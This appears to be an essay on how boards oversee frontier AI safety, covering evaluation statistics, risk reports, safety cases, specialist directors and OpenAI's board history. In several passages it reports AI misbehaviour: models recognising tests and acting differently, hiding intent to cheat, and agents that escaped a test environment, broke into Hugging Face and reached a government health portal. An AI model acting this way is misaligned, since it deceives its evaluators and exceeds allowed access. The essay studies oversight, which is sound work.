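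An AI briefing can fail in the same way. A slide headed "Cyber tests show adequate margin" might end with a sub-point that the evaluators tested an earlier version of the model, or that they gave it 20 minutes per task when a real attacker could give it a week. A useful rule is to put the biggest difference between the test and real use immediately after the result, in the same type size.

Full sentences also make authors connect their claims. A bullet such as "monitoring in place; residual risk low" leaves open whether the risk is low because of the monitoring. Karnofsky, who helped write a report for Anthropic's board and the public on the company's protections, says that putting everything in one document showed staff where their biggest weaknesses were. Later, when colleagues proposed changing a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next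 update. A written paper can therefore influence behaviour long after the meeting, which slides rarely do because few people can reconstruct the argument from them.

### Three hundred clean tests

Northmere's evaluators ask its new model 300 times, in different ways, to help with a serious cyberattack, and it refuses every time. The safety team wants to tell the committee what this shows.

Suppose the model would actually help in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it refuses once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it refuses in all 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1%, this is about 4.9%. A failure rate of 1% or higher would therefore produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say that the tests rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. The tests do not rule out a rate slightly below 1%. As a shortcut, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest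 rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

A failure rate near 1% would mean about 10,000 failures in a million such requests. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to tell. If the true rate were 0.2%, or 2,000 failures in a million, the evaluators would still see no failures in 300 tests more than half the time. To support a claim of no more than one failure in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

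The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the evaluators wrote ten basic requests and reworded each one 30 times, they may have learned little more than they would have from ten tests. Ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. Real attackers also differ from a random sample of users because they keep trying until something works, then share it with others.

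A model that recognises tests weakens the limit further. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always refuses when it does. Only about 30 of the 300 tests then measure how it would behave with a real user, and 30 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 10%, or 100,000 in a million. If it recognises every test, the 300 refusals place no limit on its failure rate in real use. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but it may recognise a test without writing so, and they therefore can't work out exactly how far to adjust the limit.

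Anthropic says in its prospectus that models' potential awareness of tests is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, because a model that recognises 300 tests may well recognise 3,000. Evaluators would need tests that look more like real use, or evidence from the model's internal workings.

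Here is a reassuring way to report the result:

> The model passed all 300 cyber safety tests.

And here is an adequate one:

> The model refused all 300 test requests. Even if these tests matched real use, it could still fail to refuse up to 10,000 requests in a million. In 120 of its responses, it wrote that it might be in a test. Excluding those raises the limit to about 17,000, and the model may have recognised other tests without mentioning it. We therefore rely mainly on the filters, which outside testers have not yet tried to defeat.

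The adequate version takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to read. The director needs no statistics to understand it, and the last sentence gives her an obvious condition to impose, that outside testers try to defeat the filters before the release. She might still reasonably approve the model. If each failure would help someone write slightly better spam, 10,000 failures in a million might be tolerable, but if one failure could help shut down a hospital, she would want much stronger evidence.

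### A 186-page report and a part-time director

Anthropic's board receives each Risk Report. The August 2026 report has 186 pages, which would take a director more than nine hours to read at three minutes a page. It covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A director could not safely skip much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that almost all of it was meaningfully new. He had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

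Even professional readers may miss what matters in such a document. Most news coverage led with the new misalignment rating, but The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was the failure of the bioweapon classifiers, which appeared in the fourth section. Whether or not that is right, a prominent rating draws attention away from facts later in the document. A director with one evening to read it would probably also have focused on the summary and the ratings.

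A long report is still useful because specialists, outside reviewers and worried employees can check it, and its writers know they will. The safety executive should summarize it for the committee in two or three pages that address the decision the directors face and give page references for each claim. The committee could also pick one claim from each report and ask staff to trace it from the summary back to the raw results. This might take an hour, and because staff don't know which claim the directors will pick, they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

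The summary should put failures before ratings. The August summary might have begun with the fact that a safeguard had not run for eleven months. It could then have explained what Anthropic had done about it and how the company knew the other safeguards were running, before giving the rating of "Low".

### How the prospectus describes catastrophe

Anthropic's directors also have their names on another description of the company's risks, the prospectus for its share sale. Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

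Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank in places. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also admits that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their objectives. But much of the harm the prospectus describes is to Anthropic itself. If models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, it lists "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage to the business among the results. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) had predicted in September that dangers to the public would be presented as risks to the company, and it was partly right. Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus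 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

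The difference does not show that Anthropic misled investors. Securities law requires companies to explain how investors could lose money, and lawyers have good reasons to avoid stating a probability that nobody can verify. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and many researchers would give a much lower one. He was also talking about future systems. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's Risk Report had found, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI.

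But a committee paper written like the prospectus would be inadequate for directors, because it would describe a disaster mainly as a problem for the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express fear privately. If he is right, directors should make sure they hear those fears, and a private session with the safety executive is a natural place to ask about them.

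Hubinger's caveat also suggests that the committee needs two kinds of briefing. A release paper covers one model, whose risk may be low. A second paper, perhaps twice a year, should cover where the company's research is heading and what would have to be true for that direction to be safe. Without it, directors could correctly approve ten low-risk releases in a row and never discuss the danger that the company's alignment lead considers most serious.

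### Estimates and safety cases

Some risk specialists want AI companies to estimate the probability and size of each harm. Others prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in British defence, nuclear power and railways. Northmere's might begin with the claim that its model will not materially help anyone attack a hospital. It would then make supporting claims, each with its own evidence, such as that the model cannot plan such an attack unaided, that filters block requests for help, and that staff would notice a user who got past the filters.

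An estimate lets directors compare a risk with the benefits of a release, with other risks and with last year's figure. But nobody has records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so an estimate of 0.3% may be one expert's guess, even though the decimal point makes it look like a measurement.

A safety case suits a non-specialist director better in one respect, because she can follow the reasoning even if she can't assess the evidence. She can ask which supporting claim the conclusion depends on most, and what would happen if it were false. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety once models reach certain capabilities. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It also says that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider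 whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

People who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find reasons that it is. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, which should have identified the danger, was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Karnofsky makes a related point in favour of Risk Reports, which are only supposed to describe the level of risk, whereas a safety case presumes that the company has met a standard.

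Companies can combine the two methods. Suppose Northmere's team thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can plan a hospital attack, a 50% chance that a capable criminal tries to use it for one, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail against such a person. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1.5%. This figure is no more reliable than the three estimates behind it, but seeing them separately is useful. If the true chance of the safeguards failing is 50%, the risk rises to 7.5%, so the director knows that testing the safeguards is worth paying for. She can also ask whether the three chances are independent, since a criminal skilled enough to plan such an attack may also be better at getting past safeguards.

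A briefing on a frontier model should begin with the team's safety argument, giving numbers where the team has data and honest ranges where it is guessing. Someone who did not write the argument should then try to refute it, and the committee should see that attempt. Anthropic moved towards a more explicit approach in August when it formalised its reasoning about misalignment, though *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the company's treatment of automated research and weapons as less formal.

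### Questions that need no technical training

A director can ask the following questions about almost any safety paper. They work best if she sends them to the safety executive before the meeting, because a careful answer may take a day or two.

- If this paper is wrong, who gets hurt, and how many of them are our customers?
- If the model were dangerous, which of these test results would have been different?
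- Did you change any test, or the way you scored it, after you saw the first results? What was the original result?
- What is the biggest difference between the test and the way people will really use the model?
- Which safeguard are you relying on most? When did somebody last check that it was on, and what is left if it fails?
- You wrote "low". What range of probabilities did you have in mind, and would your colleagues give the same range?
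- Would you make the same recommendation if we had no competitors?
- Who on your staff would have written a different recommendation, and can we hear from them directly?
- What result would have made you advise against the release, and did you write that down before the tests?
- If we wait six weeks, what will we know that we don't know now?
- If we approve this today and regret it next month, what will we be unable to take back?

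## Whether the committee needs AI specialists among its members

A non-specialist director can ask all those questions and still be unable to tell whether an answer is good or only sounds good. OpenAI has AI researchers on its committee to judge the answers. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, chairs it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Neither of the two members of Anthropic's committee has a background in AI research. Vas Narasimhan runs Novartis, and Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House.

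### What each kind of director would notice

Suppose Northmere's safety executive reports that its new model used to write about cheating in its reasoning on 8% of coding tasks, and that further training has cut this to 0.5%. Most directors would be pleased, but an AI researcher would ask what the training had penalised. If it penalised writing about cheating, the model may still cheat as often as before without writing about it. The safety team would then have lost a warning sign while reporting progress. OpenAI acknowledged the underlying problem in November, when it noted that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

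A specialist may also know of research that the paper leaves out, and staff will probably write more carefully if they know that one of their readers can catch a weak claim.

The best argument for appointing someone like Narasimhan is that many failures aren't technical. When Anthropic announced his appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed that he had brought medicines to patients "in one of the most regulated industries". A drug company normally has to specify what a trial will measure before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards. It also has to keep collecting reports of side effects once the drug is on sale.

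Narasimhan has also seen such a system go wrong. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that AveXis, a Novartis subsidiary, had known about manipulated data from animal tests before the agency approved its gene therapy, Zolgensma, but had reported it only afterwards. The agency thought the treatment should stay on the market. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation first, and later promised to report credible allegations about its data within five working days. The episode gives Narasimhan, as a director, good reason to ask how soon Anthropic's managers would tell him about a flawed test.

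A director who doesn't know machine learning, such as a former finance chief, can still ask for monthly proof that each safeguard is running. Asking for that proof might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers much sooner.

But experience with medicines can also mislead. Unlike a medicine, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Regulators also have the final say on medicines, so Narasimhan has never had to be the last person to judge the evidence.

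The term "AI specialist" also covers several different skills. Kolter and Christiano can judge claims about how a model learns, but neither is a virologist. When OpenAI's committee discusses a bioweapons test, all five members probably rely on other people's expertise.

### Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation said that Christiano had been "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". When he joined, he had already said they were not, stating on 9 September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track.

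Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI systems might be able to do all of this research within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then build better automated researchers. Within six months, the field might make more progress in algorithms than it has since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago. He calls the evidence for such a feedback loop very uncertain.

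Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this risk is no longer just theoretical. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

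In a footnote he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warns that these are subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expects the annual risk to grow. These figures are clearer for his fellow directors to argue with than words like "low" or "elevated". But they aren't estimates of the risk from OpenAI's next model, and he could consistently believe them and still vote to approve every release that comes before him.

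*OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, *Business Standard*) is a headline that fairly reflects Christiano's phrase "including OpenAI". But he also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He joined because he believed the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. Christiano, who sits on the committee, has said publicly that he wants developers to share evidence about risks and safeguards, work towards common standards, and slow development where necessary.

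### Two posts at once

Christiano has kept his government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), reported that his holding both posts had prompted discussion of a possible conflict of interest, and that the US government had not formally responded. The concern is reasonable, but the article is poor evidence of a wide controversy because it names no critic and wrongly describes him as the head of CAISI.

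His recusals cover the most obvious conflicts. He won't assess a company he helps oversee, or any of its rivals, since a harsh finding about a rival could help OpenAI.

The recusals leave some difficulties. CAISI also works on standards, and a general standard for testing models would affect OpenAI even if nobody classed it as an OpenAI matter. Christiano may know confidential information about competitors' models from his earlier government work, and he would have to keep it out of the committee's discussions of marginal risk, where it would be most useful. His colleagues at CAISI have to evaluate OpenAI's models knowing that he sits on its board. The government also loses his help with evaluations, work the Foundation praised him for.

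In his earlier job at OpenAI, he also contributed to a training method that the company still builds on. The announcement doesn't say whether he still has a financial interest from that job, which OpenAI could easily clarify. Giving up the government post would solve the other problems more cleanly than recusal, though it would set CAISI back somewhat.

These difficulties come partly from seeking a specialist. Few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge OpenAI's staff, and most of them have worked for a developer, a government tester or an outside evaluator. A company that ruled out everyone with that background would have few candidates left.

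### Rules that ask for expertise

American securities rules offer a mild way to encourage expertise. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company must disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert", and either name that person or explain why it has none. The stock exchanges separately require some financial skill on the committee. A financial expert must understand accounting principles, internal controls and the committee's role, and must have prepared, audited or analysed comparable accounts, or actively supervised people who did.

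Under the rule, being named as the expert also does not increase a director's legal duties or reduce anyone else's. This is sensible, because otherwise qualified people might refuse to be named, and the other directors might leave the accounts to the expert.

Under a similar rule for AI, each developer would have to name a committee member who can assess a capability evaluation unaided, or explain why it has none. OpenAI could name Kolter or Christiano, while Anthropic would have to explain. The qualification would need a careful definition, because if experience supervising engineers counted, almost any technology executive would qualify and investors would learn very little from the disclosure.

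The Federal Reserve's experience requirement for bank risk committees goes further, because banks cannot meet it by disclosure alone. The largest banks need a committee member who has managed risk at a financial firm. For banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, experience managing risk at any large, complex firm is enough, so a pharmaceutical executive might qualify. Risk management experience is closer to what Anthropic's two directors offer than to what Kolter offers.

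*In Search of Risk Experts for Boards* (2012) reports that requirements for risk expertise on boards created a demand for risk experts. These requirements may have changed boards less than regulators hoped. In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) studied banks in 90 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that directors were highly independent but had little prior banking experience. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum found that board competence in Germany improved only slightly despite new legislation.

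### Financial experts before the 2008 crisis

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it.

The study's working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), covered between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. The published version may use a different sample. Financial experts made up on average only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. The average institution's shares lost 40% of their value in 2007 and 2008, and otherwise similar institutions whose share of experts was one standard deviation higher tended to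 lose about 5 percentage points more.

The link is less certain than those figures suggest. When the researchers also controlled for property loans, mortgage-backed securities and reliance on deposits, the link disappeared in the full sample and remained only among larger banks. They also warned that banks already inclined to take risks might have attracted financial experts.

In a 2011 summary of the research, Minton and colleagues offered two explanations. Financial experts may understand that shareholders keep the gains from a successful gamble while others bear part of the losses, so an expert loyal to shareholders favours more risk. Or experts may be too comfortable with complicated investments because they are familiar with them. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans.

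Other studies, however, link directors' financial expertise to better results at banks. In *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, Fernandes and Fich (2009) found that, among 398 American banks, those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better returns in the crisis and were less likely to fail. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) studied the careers of 593 board members at Germany's 29 largest banks and linked a lack of financial competence to larger losses. But directors' experience differed sharply between state-owned and private banks, so ownership may explain some of that result. Among 72 listed European banks, Mateus found that the better performers had more banking experts on their supervisory boards.

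*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that at 200 small German cooperative banks, more expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk but not with better performance. *Financial Experts on the Board* (Apergis, 2019) linked financial expertise on British banks' boards to both higher risk and better performance.

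The studies probably disagree partly because they define experts differently. Minton and colleagues included accountants, company treasurers and business professors, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. They report that Fernandes and Fich measured directors' years of banking experience. If this explains the difference, directors who know the particular business protect a company better than those with a general background in finance. For an AI company, that would be a reason not to treat a software executive as an AI safety specialist.

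The bank studies measure what happened to banks and their shareholders, so they do not show that AI researchers would make a safety committee reckless. The first of Minton and colleagues' explanations depends on directors serving shareholders. It therefore applies better to Anthropic's directors, who must weigh stockholders' interests, than to OpenAI's committee, which must ignore them. The second explanation is less of a concern with Christiano than with someone who has spent a career shipping models. Because technical knowledge helps directors see a risk but doesn't make them unwilling to take it, a company choosing a specialist should look for evidence that the person has opposed colleagues before.

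### Advisers, training and staff

A committee without specialists can hire them as advisers. Unlike permanent members, advisers can change with the agenda, with a virologist at one meeting and a security engineer at the next. But advisers have no vote, and they usually answer only the questions that directors think to ask. If the chief executive's office picks and pays them, they do little to make the committee more independent.

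American rules give a listed company's audit committee the right to hire advisers at the company's expense. Alphabet and Meta oversee major risks through their audit committees, which could presumably use this right to hire an AI evaluator. A separate safety committee like Anthropic's does not automatically have the same right, so its charter should grant it.

Training existing directors is cheaper than recruiting specialists. A short course can teach them what a capability threshold is and why 300 tests without a failure are weak evidence of safety, but it won't teach them to find flaws in a new evaluation. A better exercise would be to give directors an old safety paper with a known mistake and see whether they find it.

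Directors may learn more from serving on the board than from any course. Fernandes and Fich (2022), in *Are outside directors with greater board tenure valuable?*, found that financial experience gained through long service on a bank's own board was more useful in the crisis than experience gained elsewhere. Directors of AI companies have had little time to gain such experience. Nobody has served on OpenAI's committee for more than about two and a half years, and models have changed a great deal in that time.

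The strongest substitute for specialist members is a technical secretariat, a small staff that the committee hires and only the committee can dismiss. The staff could read a 186-page Risk Report in full, trace its claims to the raw results, and rerun a test that looked odd. At Northmere, five staff at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, less than 2% of what the company would earn by releasing its model six weeks early. The main danger is that directors come to depend on the secretariat's summaries as they once depended on management's. A specialist on the committee can guard against this because she can tell when the staff have missed something.

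The companies disclose very little about outside advisers, technical training or dedicated staff for their directors' oversight of AI. The outside advisers that OpenAI named in 2024, Joyce and Carlin, came from security, not machine learning. OpenAI's annual training covers directors' legal duties, and the company has not announced a secretariat. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have described any of these kinds of support.

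Anthropic has put more of its outside expertise in its trust. In October it added Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist who worked on the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A physicist who has spent decades distinguishing weak signals from instrument errors could be very good at questioning an evaluation, even without a background in AI. But Stubbs is a trustee, not a member of the safety and risk committee. The trust could help the committee more directly by appointing an AI safety specialist to the board seat that was still empty in early October, and the board could then make that director the committee's third member.

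## Whether bad news reached directors, and what they did, 2022 to 2026

Even a committee member with specialist knowledge can judge only the evidence she receives. Whether directors receive that evidence is easiest to check at OpenAI, because former directors and executives testified about what the board had known when *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in spring 2026. Much of what they described happened before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) existed, when the nonprofit's full board oversaw safety.

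### How directors learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports testimony from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and then a director, that the board found out from social media and not from the company's leaders. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, reports that Toner first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true, since directors may have found out in different ways, but in neither did the news come from Altman.

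Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony in his lawsuit would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Toner's account.

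Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were all directors, so several members of the board presumably knew about the launch before it happened. The outside directors, whose job was to check the executives, did not know. A company can truthfully say that "members of the board" knew about a decision even when its independent directors were not informed.

Altman may not have thought he was hiding anything. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a free research preview, and few people at the company seem to have expected it to become so popular. A rule that executives must tell directors about dangerous new capabilities would probably not have covered the launch, because ChatGPT mattered mostly for the number of people who used it. To avoid the same surprise, Northmere, the invented company, would have to include the public release of any new product in its list of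 events to report, however modest the model behind it.

### Missing safety reviews

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that was not part of the board of directors, reviewed models before release. According to AIChief, former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before this group had evaluated it. She said the model itself posed no significant risk, but she wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

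Campbell was right to separate the missing review from the harm. If executives tell directors only about incidents that hurt someone, directors will not learn that staff or partners have begun to skip a safety check until a serious problem gets through. Her account covers the missing review but not what Altman told the directors about it. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also gave a "speculative opinion" that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

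*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

This may be the same episode that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, raised with another witness. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk's side had paid at least $300,000, was giving an opinion on governance and had no knowledge of the events, so his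 answer does not help establish what Altman did. It is still sound advice for directors, who would otherwise be tempted to drop the matter once the model proved harmless.

Murati was describing what Altman told an executive, but her account shows how an error could reach directors through honest people. If she had believed him and a director had then asked her about the missing review, she would have replied in good faith that the lawyers had approved skipping it. A safety executive with her own reporting line to the committee could have repeated the mistake just as easily. A director could catch such an error by asking for the lawyers' approval in writing, which requires no technical training.

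### The dismissal and the return

By autumn 2023, OpenAI's outside directors knew a good deal about senior staff's complaints. They had learned of them slowly, and mostly because Sutskever decided to tell them. He had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He testified that he spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

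*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said Sutskever's decision to confide in her and others was a starting point for Altman's dismissal. It also reports that Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying".

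As a director and co-founder, Sutskever had better access to the board than any standing reporting line could give a safety executive. He needed nobody's permission to speak to the other directors, but he still waited for months. This should trouble advocates of dual reporting, because it suggests that people with a right to speak may hold back when the bad news is about their boss. Regular private sessions might have helped. When a director asks every quarter whether the chief executive has misled anyone, it is easier to answer, and the person answering doesn't have to build a case first.

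Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said in her deposition that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She described "repeated crisis events" and said that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

One of her complaints concerned the board's membership. Toner had published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman then misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner. If that account is accurate, the dispute went beyond briefings, because a chief executive who can turn directors against one another may be able to choose which of them hear bad news in the future.

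OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was chief executive again. Adam D'Angelo, who now sits on the Safety and Security Committee, was the only director who had voted for the dismissal and kept his seat.

The directors lost partly because they had explained so little. Murati had serious complaints about Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had repeatedly asked directors what had happened and had received no meaningful answer, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, which takes its title from his description of how the board handled the matter. Nadella denied that Microsoft had pressured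 the board to take Altman back, though he admitted that it wanted stability. He was not a neutral judge, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built products on its models.

Directors who act on private warnings have to persuade people who have not heard them. A pattern of small deceptions is especially hard to explain in a public statement, because each example sounds trivial and listing them all exposes the employees who came forward. The OpenAI directors might have done better by publishing a dated list of events, such as a launch they had not heard about and a review that had not taken place. Employees could then have argued about whether those events justified a dismissal, rather than about what the board was hiding.

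### What the review found, and Altman's side

According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal. This counts against the popular story that the directors had discovered a frightening new model and tried to stop it. Toner's stated reasons also fit the finding. She cited concerns about Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, complaints from his management team, and his "manipulation of board processes".

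But a director cannot separate trust from safety as easily as the finding suggests. The outside directors could not run GPT-4's tests themselves, so almost everything they knew about its safety came from people who worked for Altman. If they no longer believed what he told them, they could not judge a release properly, even if no particular model worried them. The review is best read as meaning that no specific danger triggered the vote. McCauley said at the trial that the directors were losing confidence in their oversight of the business when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

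Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). His wording is close to the review's. He denied creating a culture of lying. When Molo pressed him on what former directors had said, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusation. He said he had fully disclosed his conflicts over investments in companies that did business with OpenAI and had recused himself where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reports.

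Altman also questioned the directors' explanation. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, according to Daily Journal, adding that they had asked him to come back the next morning. His doubt is fair, because people who believe a chief executive lies habitually don't usually ask him to return so soon. Sutskever's testimony suggests an explanation. He signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and he later said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He could have thought both that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI would not survive without him.

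Nearly everyone who testified had an interest in the outcome. Toner and McCauley were defending a vote that cost them their seats, Murati runs a competing start-up, and Altman could have lost his job. I would give the most weight to Murati's and Sutskever's evidence, because each of them helped Altman stay or wanted him to, and so had less reason to exaggerate his faults.

 Neither was trying to get rid of him at the trial, and both still described him as dishonest.

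The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the directors in 2023.

Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. Still, OpenAI did change how it handled major launches. The outside directors had not known in 2022 that ChatGPT was coming, but Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported that the SSC saw the test results for o1-preview before the model launched in September 2024.

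### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Raj noted that the agents had entered outside systems without the knowledge of OpenAI's researchers.

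During that first week, no reporting line could have helped the directors, because nobody at OpenAI knew the bad news. The company's main fixes address this failure to notice the problem. OpenAI wrote in November that it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, and that it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. Better monitoring gives the safety executive information to report, but it does not determine whether she reports it to the committee or only to her manager. That question first arose on 20 July.

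The SSC's part in what followed is unclear. Zico Kolter may have heard within hours through his observer's seat on the commercial board. If he did, the arrangement worked, though outsiders could not see that it had. If the committee had to wait for the August report, it learned the details at the same time as everyone else, more than five weeks after the company had identified its agents.

The second incident took longer to come to light. In June, OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It may have spent some of that time investigating what had happened, which would be reasonable before making a report.

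The need to investigate is a weaker reason to delay telling directors. They can be told that something has happened before anyone knows exactly what, and they have a duty to respond to serious warnings. Under a 24-hour rule like the one proposed for Northmere, the SSC would have known in August.

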